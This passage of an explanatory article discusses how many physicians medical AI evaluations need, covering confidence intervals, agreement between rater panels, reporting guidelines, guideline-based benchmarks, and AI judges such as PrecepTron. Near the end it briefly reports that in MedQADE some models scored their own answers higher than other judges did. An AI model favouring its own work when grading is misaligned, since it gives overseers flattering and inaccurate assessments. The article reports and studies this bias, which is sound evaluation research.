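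| Physicians | Margin of error (points either way) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 51 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 |

Going from two physicians to three therefore helps far more than going from five to ten. All these margins assume that the team chose the physicians at random, but teams seldom choose either physicians or cases that way.

A team with only two physicians can take an estimate of the spread from earlier studies. If larger panels on similar tests had shown the same spread, the margin for two would be about 8 points instead of 51. The smaller margin depends on the earlier physicians and tests being comparable, and the team's report should say so.

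Using only two raters as the standard for judging an AI's scores causes similar problems. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025) compared LLMs' scores for 21 medical students with those of two human raters, and acknowledges that two raters were too few for a robust expert benchmark.

A joint score is a single observation, so it can't be used to estimate how much scores vary between groups of physicians. MEDSYN's two physicians jointly scored 72.11% on 398 cases. The 95% interval of about 67.5% to 76.3% reflects only the choice of cases, so it applies to the same two people working together on more cases of the same kind, not to another pair.

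The two senior physicians got the final diagnosis right in 30 more cases than the best model, and that lead is probably not due to chance in which cases were selected. If the pair's accuracy on each case were independent of the model's, *p* would be about 0.02, and it would be lower if they tended to find the same cases easy. The study is therefore decent evidence that this pair beat this model. It doesn't show how many other pairs of senior physicians would have done so, and testing the same two physicians on 4,000 cases wouldn't have shown that either.

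### Would a second panel reach the same result?

The most direct way to check a panel's scores is to have a second panel score the same answers. He, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Authoritative Textbook-Augmented Large Language Models for High-Altitude Public Health Medical Education*, did this with answers to 80 questions on high-altitude medicine. One panel of eight physicians came from a hospital in Beijing and the other from a hospital in Lhasa. Each panel discussed every answer without knowing which of four LLMs had written it, and agreed on scores from 0 to 10 for four qualities.

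| System | Beijing panel, mean | Lhasa panel, mean |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.53 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 7.33 | 7.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.88 | 6.94 |
| Tencent HY 2.0 | 6.06 | 6.36 |

The panels ranked the systems in the same order, although the Lhasa panel scored every system slightly higher. On individual answers, the ICC for a single panel's score was between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on the system. That is much better than most of the single-physician figures in the previous section, but each score here combined eight people's views.

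Some of this agreement came from the study's design, because the 16 physicians had trained on the same rubric and specialists from the same two hospitals had written the questions and reference answers. The ranking was also uncertain. Changing the panel raised the score of Tencent's model by 0.30 points, more than DeepSeek's 0.20-point lead over Gemini in Beijing. If only Gemini's score had risen that much, it would have overtaken DeepSeek.

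The ranking changed when He and colleagues used a different scoring formula to choose a model for further development. The formula gave 60% of the weight to answer quality and 40% to consistency across three runs, which moved GPT-5.2 ahead of Gemini into second place. GPT-5.2's high consistency score came mainly from programs that compared the wording of its answers. When physicians compared the meaning, DeepSeek was the most consistent.

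Absolute scores matter again when a team compares ratings from different sessions. After a two-week break, the panels scored a version of DeepSeek R1 that could look up passages in four textbooks. Its median score was 8.00, compared with 7.63 for the original. The two panels' average scores for identical answers had differed by up to 0.30 points, so a similar change in strictness over the two weeks could explain much of the gain. Mixing some of the original answers into the second session would have shown whether the panels' standards had changed.

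ClinConsensus used two much larger physician cohorts, one of 90, mostly residents, and one of 45, mostly attending physicians. Both cohorts judged 11 systems' answers to 250 cases, each answer against 30 criteria, which gave 82,500 matched decisions. Their totals were close, with one cohort counting 51.0% of the criteria as met and the other 54.3%.

The two cohorts agreed less on individual decisions than on the totals. Their agreement on each system, measured as macro F1, ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 and averaged 0.772. Since "met" and "not met" were about equally common, that average means the cohorts disagreed on roughly 23% of decisions. Only the more generous cohort counted the criterion as met in about 13% of all decisions, and only the other did in about 10%, so most of the disagreement cancelled out in the totals.

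The cohort sizes of 90 and 45 also overstate how many doctors judged each system. In the second cohort, DeepSeek V3.2 had 31 annotators and Gemini 3.1 Pro had four. The four systems with the highest agreement all had at least 21 annotators from that cohort, and the other seven had 12 or fewer. ClinConsensus attributes low agreement to answers that were sensible but left details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. That is plausible, but some of the difference in agreement between systems may reflect who rated them.

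The cohort comparison covers individual decisions, so it doesn't show whether both groups would have ranked the 11 systems in the same order. ClinConsensus compared rankings from two AI judges, one trained on physicians' decisions. The scores they gave differed by 8.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2 came first in both rankings, and four systems were in both top fives, but some other systems ranked differently. The correlation between the rankings was 0.79, where 1 means an identical order.

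On this evidence, large gaps between systems tend to persist when the raters change, while systems with similar scores may switch ranks and absolute scores shift. But the evidence comes from only two studies, and both used Chinese physicians working from shared criteria, which probably increased agreement.

### What a small panel does well

One competent reader can prove that a failure exists. Both high-altitude panels gave Tencent's answer to question 34 a score of 1 out of 10, and He and colleagues found it clinically worthless when they read it. A single physician could have established that. Similarly, one answer recommending a fatal dose and one person qualified to recognise it are enough to show that a system can make that error.

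Small panels will find common failures quickly. If 5% of a system's answers contain a serious error, a sample of 50 answers has a 92% chance of including at least one. At a rate of 1%, the chance is 39%.

A physician can also describe what went wrong, which is often more useful to developers than a score. The Nigerian rater who objected to impractical ultrasound scans identified something specific to fix, whether or not a second rater would have deducted the same number of points. Similarly, one physician can prove that a case is faulty by showing that the record lacks the value needed for the answer, and a vote among ten colleagues would add little.

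Detecting a large difference doesn't take many cases either. If only the first system is right on 20 of 50 cases and only the second is right on two, *p* is about 0.0001. When every rater also finds a gap that large, differences in taste are unlikely to explain it.

A small panel is probably most useful for rejecting systems that aren't good enough. If two specialists find serious errors in five of 50 answers, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 22%. A hospital that will accept at most one serious error in 100 can reject the system on that evidence. Clearing a system takes much more work, because a team needs about 300 answers without a serious error to support the same limit.

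### What it can't support

Two or three physicians can't realistically review enough answers to measure rates of rare harm. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one answer in 1,000, they would have to review about 3,000 answers and find none. This assumes they never miss an error. If they catch only 70% of serious errors, finding none in 300 answers supports an upper bound on the error rate of 1.4% instead of 1.0%. Planting faults in some answers, as suggested earlier for case checkers, would show roughly how many errors the physicians miss. The CHART Collaborative (2025), in *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies*, suggests a similar check, using deliberately better and worse answers, to show that raters are fair.

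*A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* tested five chatbots on 61 questions. It found unsafe or potentially misleading content from every chatbot and no detectable overall difference in safety. The confidence intervals were wide because there were so few questions. Three unsafe answers out of 61, for example, would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 14%. The paper sensibly concludes that its results do not establish equivalent safety.

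Parity with doctors in general is just as difficult to establish. A result of "no significant difference" may only mean that the study was small. If a system and a physician each win five of 50 shared cases and tie on the rest, the true difference could still be about 12 points in either direction. That range doesn't include the uncertainty about how other physicians would perform. A team that wants to claim parity should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit.

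Adding more physicians doesn't fix a comparison made under unequal conditions. When doctors wrote their own answers to 285 ClinConsensus cases, they met only 34% of the criteria, a lower share than any of the 11 systems met on the full benchmark. But other physicians marked the doctors' answers, while a stricter AI judge marked the systems', and the two sets of cases differed. The doctors presumably also wrote as busy doctors do, without trying to cover 30 points. ClinConsensus uses the 34% only to set a threshold for its scoring.

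Showing that a result holds in another country requires cases and physicians from that country. ClinConsensus includes criteria on Chinese guidelines, drug approvals and insurance, and its stated limitations include the need for revalidation before use in other health systems. He and colleagues are similarly cautious about applying their results to other low-resource regions. Doubling a panel at the same hospital would make the estimate for that hospital more precise, but it would not show whether the estimate applies in another country, such as Kenya.

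No number of physicians can establish how dependable a system is from one run per case. If a system gives a harmful answer to a particular patient's question in one run out of ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, and ten runs will miss it 35% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. He et al. asked every question three times, but their panels scored only the first answer for quality, so the results can't show how often a good first answer preceded a bad one.

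Physicians can't read 29 answers to every case, but they can read several for the few cases where a mistake would be most dangerous. For estimating average accuracy, new cases are a better use of their time than more answers to the same case. Repeated runs also can't reveal an error caused by the prompt's wording, since every run uses the same prompt.

### Wording that fits the design

Most overclaiming is easy to avoid by describing what the team did and whom it involved.

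| What the team did | Wording the result supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One physician found a dangerous answer | "The system can recommend a dangerous dose" | "The system often recommends dangerous doses" |
| Two physicians read 50 answers and found no serious error | "We found no serious errors in 50 answers; on similar cases the rate could be as high as 5.8%" | "The system is safe" |
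| Two physicians took the test separately | "The system scored higher than either physician" | "The system outperforms physicians" |
| Two physicians gave joint answers | "The system scored lower than this pair working together" | "The system is worse than senior physicians" |
| Three blinded raters scored two systems | "All three raters gave system A the higher average" | "Physicians prefer system A" |
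| Two panels scored the same answers | "Both panels put the systems in the same order" | "The scores don't depend on the raters" |
| The team ran each of 50 cases ten times | "The diagnosis was correct in all ten runs on 42 cases" | "The system is reliable" |

Some recent papers already limit their claims to the questions they asked and the period they tested. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* used 15 queries from Google Trends and calls its statistical results conditional on that selected set. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* says its findings describe answers from a defined period and aren't permanent rankings. A similar sentence about the physicians would be just as helpful: "These results are conditional on the three raters, all of whom work at one hospital."

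### What reporting guidelines require

The reporting guideline to use depends on the study. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) present CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, for studies that test chatbots' health advice. They had reviewed 137 earlier studies and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the queries or the number of prompts.

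Under CHART, a report should state how many people rated the answers, what expertise they had and whether they knew which chatbot had written each one. It should also describe any reproducibility test and how the team checked for harmful answers. The sample size item covers the number of chatbot responses, so a team can complete it without explaining why it used two raters rather than ten.

A fully reported study can still have poor methods, as the CHART Collaborative acknowledges about its own examples. In an invented study of appendicitis advice, a surgical resident and a patient rate ChatGPT's answers without blinding, and the sample text satisfies the checklist by stating that nobody assessed reproducibility. The example also contradicts itself about harm. Two surgeons think that one wrong answer could have caused considerable harm, but the next entry says the team detected no harmful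 responses.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers medical studies of LLMs more broadly and has the most detailed requirements for raters. Under the guideline, a study should report the assessors' qualifications and demographics, the instructions they received and how well they agreed. If people labelled the data, it should also report how many there were, their experience and the share of items that more than one person labelled. That share would show, for example, whether a second physician checked only a tenth of the cases.

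*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of STARD-AI, which is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Its items cover the annotators' experience, the reason for choosing the reference standard, and whether the people who set that standard could see the AI's result. Reporting whether they could see it would reveal the risk of anchoring in a design like the NHS medication study. Authors should also give confidence intervals and explain the intended sample size. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the sample-size row is blank.

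The DECIDE-AI guideline is for early clinical evaluations of decision support systems, so it suits a study like the one in the Nairobi clinics better than it suits a panel reading stored cases. Physicians in an early clinical evaluation mainly use the system, and a team that also has raters will need one of the other guidelines for the raters.

Studies do not always follow reporting guidelines. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, a 2026 review of 24 studies, found that 14 either did not blind their evaluators or did not report whether they had. Only ten gave a statistic for agreement between raters. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* followed the CHART checklist but states that doing so did not validate the paper's method of evaluating answers.

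The reporting guidelines CHART, TRIPOD-LLM and STARD-AI have no specific item on why a team chose its number of physicians or how much the result might change with different physicians. A team can address both points by explaining the number, publishing each physician's scores separately and stating whether its confidence intervals account for the choice of physicians or only the choice of cases.

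## Using guidelines and AI judges to extend a small panel

A team with three physicians and a thousand answers to score can recruit more physicians, score against published guidelines, or use an AI judge (a language model that scores answers in place of a physician). These options differ in their costs and assumptions.

| Route | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| More physicians | A further reading for every extra answer or opinion | The new physicians resemble the doctors whose opinion matters |
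| Published guidelines | Turning recommendations into criteria and keeping them current | The recommendation fits this patient, in this country, this year |
| AI judge | At least 50–100 answers scored by physicians for each new task | The panel's standard is sound, and the judge applies it correctly to new answers |

Feng and colleagues recruited 149 physicians, but most academic teams couldn't afford to do that for every new model. Large-scale recruitment is also the only way to directly reduce the uncertainty that comes from which physicians took part. An AI judge increases the number of answers, *n*, in the generalizability formula, but not the number of people behind the standard, *k*.

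### Scoring against guidelines

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, criticize HealthBench for relying on expert opinion instead of stronger clinical evidence, which may make regional habits and individual doctors' quirks the standard for everyone. They propose tying scores to versioned guidelines that rate the certainty of their evidence. *GAPS* (2025), which generates its criteria automatically from guidelines, adds that the people who wrote HealthBench's criteria gave no clear reason for weighting some above others.

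But experts' criteria may not differ much from guidelines. *Position* (2026) checked the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a later test built on clinicians' own chats with AI. Of these, 150 concerned non-medical matters such as formatting. Guidelines supported 881 of the other 985 (89%) and contradicted 28. For most of the rest, the guideline didn't cover the subject. An AI system did most of the matching, and *Position* lowers its estimate to 86% to allow for errors. It did not check whether the experts had left out guideline recommendations that belonged in the test.

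Guideline-based scores are easier to audit than a panel's. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a collection of about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, textbooks and similar documents. The benchmark links each medical criterion to a record of the exact passage, its version and, where relevant, the patients, region and threshold it covers, so a reader who disputes a score can check the source.

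A Google team automated most of the process in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, published in November 2026. Gemini models converted 436 articles from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, into lists of diagnoses, tests and complications, and into decision trees for treatment. Each path through a tree could become a fictional patient, with the article's recommendation as the reference answer. The US articles alone yielded 32,621 cases, far more than a panel could write. An AI judge graded management plans on four levels, from "adherent" to "major deviation". A major deviation is a contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening sign.

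Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 of these cases. Only 50.5% of their plans were adherent, yet just 2.0% contained a major deviation. More than half of the cases belonged to hospital or specialist care, but even on ordinary clinic cases adherence was only about 61%. The scale probably measures completeness to a large extent, since board-certified doctors are unlikely to mismanage four in ten routine patients. Doctors write short notes and put off some tests until the next visit, while a model can easily list every test and precaution. The Google team says much the same and warns that detailed criteria may reward over-testing.

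Guidelines also go out of date quickly. Between December 2025 and September 2026, BMJ revised 283 of the 354 US articles, and 140 of the revisions changed the clinical advice substantially. An answer key from December 2025 would therefore have needed correcting on about two topics in five. Advice varies by location too. The team used 82 topics with both a US and an international edition to build 731 cases for which the two editions gave different advice.

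A guideline's recommendation for one disease may be wrong for a patient who has several diseases or doesn't want the treatment. Guidelines also depend partly on expert opinion. BMJ Best Practice relies on it where evidence is scarce, and the evidence-traceable benchmark uses professional consensus statements as the second of its three tiers. A guideline therefore still partly reflects the judgment of a panel, though probably a larger one than the two doctors in a typical study.

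Guidelines are therefore most useful for settled questions such as doses, contraindications and screening thresholds. Using them for these questions leaves the physicians more time for cases that no guideline covers well.

### PrecepTron: teaching a judge one panel's standard

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI judge could learn a panel's standard from a few scores. They first assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a set of 9,217 physician scores from seven published studies. Only 11 physicians scored the 5,250 answers, which came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models.

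Leading models that received only the published rubrics disagreed with the physicians and with one another. On the Landmark Diagnostic Cases, which use a 19-point rubric, the physicians and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%. No judge was consistently strict or lenient. Claude, for example, gave lower scores than the physicians on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) (71% against 88%) but higher scores on emergency cases (82% against 78%). A team therefore can't measure a judge's strictness on one task and use it to correct scores on another.

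Buckley and colleagues then trained their own judge, PrecepTron, from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones, with a separate set for each rubric. They trained on 2 to 46 cases per task and tested on the rest. The smallest training set, two Landmark cases, included 93 scored answers. PrecepTron runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so a hospital can use it without sending records elsewhere.

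High scores were much more common than low ones, so the team repeated the rarer scores during training. Without this step, agreement on consultation notes was 77% rather than 79%, but weighted kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the judge gave the most common scores too often. Simpler methods were less dependable. Adding five scored examples to the prompt improved some tasks but lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%.

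The table gives percent agreement with the physicians' scores, with weighted kappa in brackets. On the NEJM and emergency cases, two scores agree if they differ by at most one point on a scale from 0 to 5. On the other tasks, they can differ by up to 10% of the maximum score.

| Task | Physicians with each other | PrecepTron | Same model before tuning | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
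| Difficult NEJM cases | 92 (0.68) | 92 (0.71) | 82 (0.55) | 87 (0.65) | 74 (0.56) | 83 (0.62) |
| Landmark Diagnostic Cases | 67 (0.92) | 61 (0.80) | 46 (0.62) | 30 (0.54) | 28 (0.48) | 68 (0.80) |
| Management cases | 95 (0.90) | 80 (0.78) | 72 (0.75) | 71 (0.86) | 84 (0.88) | 80 (0.88) |
| Consultation notes | 77 (0.83) | 81 (0.80) | 76 (0.54) | 75 (0.58) | 82 (0.81) | 78 (0.71) |
| Emergency cases | 88 (0.66) | 91 (0.60) | 87 (0.68) | 87 (0.72) | 91 (0.77) | 86 (0.73) |

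PrecepTron's percent agreement matched or exceeded the physicians' on three of the five tasks. It was 15 points lower than theirs on management, arguably the task closest to deciding what happens to a patient.

Agreement percentages can overstate a judge's skill. On the NEJM cases, the physicians' scores averaged 88%, or 4.4 points out of 5. The scale has no score of 1, so if all their scores were whole numbers, that average means at most a fifth of the answers scored below 3. A judge that gave every answer a 4 without reading it would have agreed with the physicians at least 80% of the time. Its kappa would have been zero, so PrecepTron's kappa of 0.71 is much better evidence of skill than its 92% agreement.

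PrecepTron also looks less exceptional when measured by kappa. On four of the five tasks, at least one untuned commercial model equalled or beat it, and Gemini's average kappa across all five was 0.75, against PrecepTron's 0.74. PrecepTron is still useful because it performs about as well as much larger models and is small enough for a hospital to run. But a team that can send its data to a provider might do just as well with a commercial judge, provided it has enough physician scores to find out which one suits the task.

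The comparison with physicians also somewhat favors the judges. Buckley and colleagues compared individual physicians with each other, but compared the judges with the physicians' reconciled or average score where there was one. It is easier to agree with a group's answer than with another individual's. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, ten physicians had an average kappa of 0.612 with one another, but 0.709 when each was compared with the majority of the other nine.

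### What the five reproduced findings show

Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to rescore the answers from five well-known studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. The main findings did not change. In one study, GPT-4 still did well on the difficult NEJM cases, and in another, a chatbot and attending physicians ranked in the same order on the quality of their written reasoning. In two others, one on diagnosis and one on management, GPT-4 equalled or outperformed physicians who had conventional resources. In the fifth, diagnostic accuracy rose between emergency triage and admission, and the model o1 performed about as well as internists.

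This is good evidence that PrecepTron had learned how those physicians score, but not that they scored correctly. If the original physicians had all given full marks to plans that omitted an important follow-up test, PrecepTron would have learned to do the same, and the findings would still have matched the original ones. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a study this way reproduces its standard without independently judging the medicine again. PrecepTron also rescored only existing text, so it didn't repeat the randomised comparisons of physicians working with and without an AI system.

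They propose a more informative use, which is to change the panel. A team could train a second AI judge on scores from specialists, or from doctors in another country, and rescore everything. If the systems ranked in the same order, the result would depend less on who had sat on the first panel. Perhaps a hundred scores from each new group could replace thousands of readings, although each judge's errors would make the comparison less precise.

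### Forty words of a case

PrecepTron also made possible an experiment that would have required thousands of readings by physicians. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 10 tokens of a case (a token is a word or part of one), then the first 20, and so on. A full case presentation has about 1,600 tokens. They used 50 NEJM cases published from 2025 onward, after the model's training data ended. For 42% of the cases, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in a list of ten after seeing 50 tokens (about 40 words) or fewer.

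The result was much weaker under stricter scoring, with the correct diagnosis among the first three suggestions in 14% of cases and first in 12%. Buckley and colleagues suggest that models match a few details to a typical patient. Familiarity with the kind of disease the journal tends to publish may also help. In one case, GPT-5 was told only that a 19-year-old woman had been admitted, and its first suggestion, an autoimmune brain disease, was correct.

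The 42% is a rough estimate, because there were only 50 cases (the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 56%) and some of the successes may be the judge's mistakes. In one case, a 70-year-old woman had a hole between her gullet and the sac around her heart, a complication of an earlier procedure for atrial fibrillation. GPT-5's first three suggestions were all forms of abnormal heart rhythm, one of them due to an overactive thyroid. PrecepTron gave the list full marks, which should mean that the correct diagnosis was on it. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgement and suggest that the judge may have learned leniency from its physicians.

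A long list of diagnoses is therefore weak evidence that a system has used the case. MEDSYN's scores for differential diagnosis may have the same problem if the models wrote longer lists than the two physicians. A panel can reduce this problem by limiting the list to three diagnoses, or by revealing the case in stages and checking whether the system revises its diagnoses as the evidence changes.

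### Other tests of AI judges

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from a jury of three models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) with physicians' scores on 300 cases from South African public hospitals. Two specialists studied each case separately, agreed on the diagnoses, and scored an LLM's diagnoses against their own on four scales from 1 to 5. Other physicians rescored 30 of the LLM's answers. The jury used the first panel's diagnoses and reasoning as its reference, so it could replace the physicians' scoring, but they still had to work through every case.

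The jury's scores averaged 0.9 to 1.3 points below the first panel's, but it ranked the answers in a fairly similar order. Rank correlations were 0.52 to 0.68 between the jury and the panel, compared with 0.11 to 0.40 between the two sets of physicians. The correlations between physicians are very uncertain because they come from only 30 answers. For the diagnosis score, the 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.67. Rouillard and colleagues then adjusted the jury's scores to the panel's scale with isotonic regression, which can stretch or shift scores but never reverses their order. This removed the average gap, and the jury ranked the top eight sources of diagnoses in almost the same order as the physicians had.

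Their most striking claim is that the jury of models probably makes fewer severe safety errors than the rescoring physicians. They counted a severe-risk error when the first panel gave an answer 1 or 2 for safety and another evaluator scored it at least three points higher. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the dangerous answers and the rescoring physicians on 16.7%, and the paper's estimated probability that the jury's true rate is lower is 96.3%. But the rescoring physicians had seen only two of the nine disputed answers, so their 16.7% must be one error in six or two in twelve. The jury's rate fits four errors in 95. Even if the physicians made two errors in twelve, a standard exact test comparing the two rates gives *p* of about 0.13.

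The standard was also imperfect. In one of the nine disputes, the first panel had marked an answer down for omitting tuberculosis, which was in fact on the list. In another, the panel knew the stroke patient was young, but the jury did not.

Combining the three models also didn't correct their errors very well. The models made eight different severe-risk errors, and five of these were made by at least two models. The jury's error rate was slightly higher than that of o3 alone. The German study, which introduced a benchmark called MedQADE with 3,800 sets of questions and answers, also found little benefit from combining models. Its best single judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, just below the 0.709 for an individual physician. The best combination of five models reached 0.695. The choice of judge mattered far more, since the weakest of the nine reached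 only 0.327.

MedQADE provides limited evidence against letting a model mark its own answers. Four of five models scored their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than judges from other model families did. The analysis didn't subtract each judge's leniency towards unrelated models, so the gap could reflect either favouritism or general leniency. Neither Buckley and colleagues nor Rouillard and colleagues found systematic self-preference. Choosing a judge from a different family is still worthwhile because it takes little effort.

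Other studies are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* tuned an AI judge's instructions separately for each criterion so that its scores would match those of six physicians. On a scale from 0 to 3, the judge's average error fell from 1.22 to 0.63 points for factual accuracy, but rose from 1.00 to 1.07 for safety and stayed at 1.67 for the quality of the final conclusion. An error of 1.67 is worse than a judge could get by giving every answer 1.5, although the published errors may include penalties for missing scores. The sample also appears to be tiny. The team set aside 30 cases for this check, but the published errors and their spreads over three runs are all consistent with averages of only six or nine ratings, the number three case assessments would supply. The changes may therefore be mostly due to chance.

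*AI Consilium* also cites two larger comparisons from 2026. In Shi and colleagues' study, more than 400 physicians rated answers to real cases at several centres, and their ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI judges. Williams and colleagues compared five AI judges with clinicians. The best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges helped little. Rouillard and colleagues describe what seems to be the same work, set in Rwanda, and report that the best judge matched on four criteria. The judges did worse on Kinyarwanda text and missed demographic biases that local doctors had spotted.

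The results may differ because the judges had different tasks. In the South African study, the judge compared a diagnosis with a reference answer, and in MedQADE it marked very short answers against reference answers. Judging whether advice suits a patient in a Rwandan clinic requires local knowledge that neither task tested. A judge that did well on another task is therefore worth trying, but it still needs to be checked against physicians on the new one.

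### Equal kappa, unequal danger

An AI judge can agree well with physicians overall and still misjudge the answers that could hurt someone. Suppose physicians read 100 answers and find ten unsafe, and two AI judges then score the same answers.

| | Cautious judge | Lax judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers caught, out of 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged, out of 90 | 6 | 0 |
| Percent agreement | 94 | 96 |
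| Kappa | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The two kappas are nearly equal, and the lax judge has the higher percent agreement even though it passes four dangerous answers. Kappa treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equal disagreements, although a missed danger may reach a patient and a false alarm takes a few minutes of a physician's time.

A judge can also show good overall agreement with physicians on a sample that contains hardly any dangerous answers. The Google team's judge gave exactly the same grade as physicians to 178 of 200 plans (89%), but the physicians had rated only one plan as a major deviation. Even if the judge caught it, a single success is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 95%. The team had also calibrated the judge on the same 200 cases, so the 89% is probably higher than it would be on new cases. The team acknowledges the shortage of dangerous plans and calls for new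 tests with more of them.

A team also can't rely on an AI judge to flag answers that need a physician's review. MedQADE let judges abstain, but the two that agreed most closely with the physicians did not abstain on any of the 19,000 answers.

A report should therefore give the number of answers that physicians considered dangerous and how many of those the judge passed. If the judge catches all of 40 dangerous answers, its true miss rate could still be about 7%. A team can weigh that risk against the extra work of checking more answers.

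### Do humans have to set the standard?

"When it comes to benchmarks, humans are the only way", by Rodman, Zwaan and colleagues, defended human benchmarks in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Manrai's "Medical AI has a measurement problem" appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. Manrai is also an author of the first piece, and he and Rodman are the senior authors of the PrecepTron study, so the two titles do not represent opposing camps.

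In that study, Buckley and colleagues cite the first piece for the view that comparing models with practising physicians has face validity, meaning that it looks like a sensible measure of what matters. They cite the second for the problems with how researchers make the comparison, such as the choice of physicians and the reliability of their ratings.

The positions are compatible because they concern different parts of the work. An AI judge has no authority of its own on what makes a treatment plan good, so someone has to set the standard, and for open questions that will usually be physicians. But physicians don't necessarily have to apply the standard to every answer themselves, and three of them may not be enough to set it. Buckley and colleagues still consider physician evaluation essential for measuring clinical impact and how people work with AI.

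*Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* points to another possible standard, what happens to patients. Physicians rated the Nairobi clinics' notes favourably, and an AI judge trained on their ratings would presumably have produced similarly favourable ratings thousands of times. Yet the later trial found no significant improvement in patients' short-term outcomes.

### Dividing sixty physician-hours

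Suppose three physicians can each give 20 hours, and reading and scoring an answer takes five minutes. Together they could score 720 answers once each. If an AI judge did most of the scoring, the same physician hours could support a larger evaluation.

| Job | Hours |
|---|---|
| Agree on the rubric, check the reference answers against current guidelines, and decide the cases that no guideline covers | 12 |
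| Separately score the same 100 randomly chosen answers, all three physicians | 25 |
| Score 40 answers with serious errors, two physicians each, mixed unlabelled among the others | 7 |
| Read 100 random answers that the judge passed as safe and up to 44 that it flagged | 12 |
| Settle disagreements and rescore a few earlier answers | 4 |

The 100 shared answers, which should come from many different cases, show how well the physicians agree with each other and whether the judge's scores come close to theirs. The team can start with an existing judge and tune it only if it agrees poorly with the physicians. Buckley and colleagues suggest using 50 to 100 scored answers from both weak and strong systems to set up a judge, and no case should appear in both the tuning and the test set. Tuning would therefore require extra physician hours or a smaller final check.

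The physicians' scores can also correct the judge's average. If the judge gives 1,000 answers an average of 62, but the physicians average 5 points higher than the judge on the random 100, the corrected estimate is 67. How much this helps depends on the correlation between judge and panel. Suppose both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 20. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls from 2.0 points, using the physicians' 100 scores alone, to about 1.4. Having the panel read 200 answers would reduce it by the same amount. With a correlation of 0.68, the best in the South African study, the correction is equivalent to having the panel read only about 35 more answers. At 0.5, this simple correction gains nothing. None of these standard errors includes the uncertainty about how other physicians would have scored.

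The 40 answers with serious errors test both the judge and the physicians. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the physicians also need to read some of the answers the judge passed. If they find no serious error in the 100 random answers, the rate among all passed answers could still be about 3%. If they find several, or if the judge misses more than one or two of the 40, the physicians should take over the safety scoring and leave the judge to score qualities such as completeness, where its mistakes do less harm.
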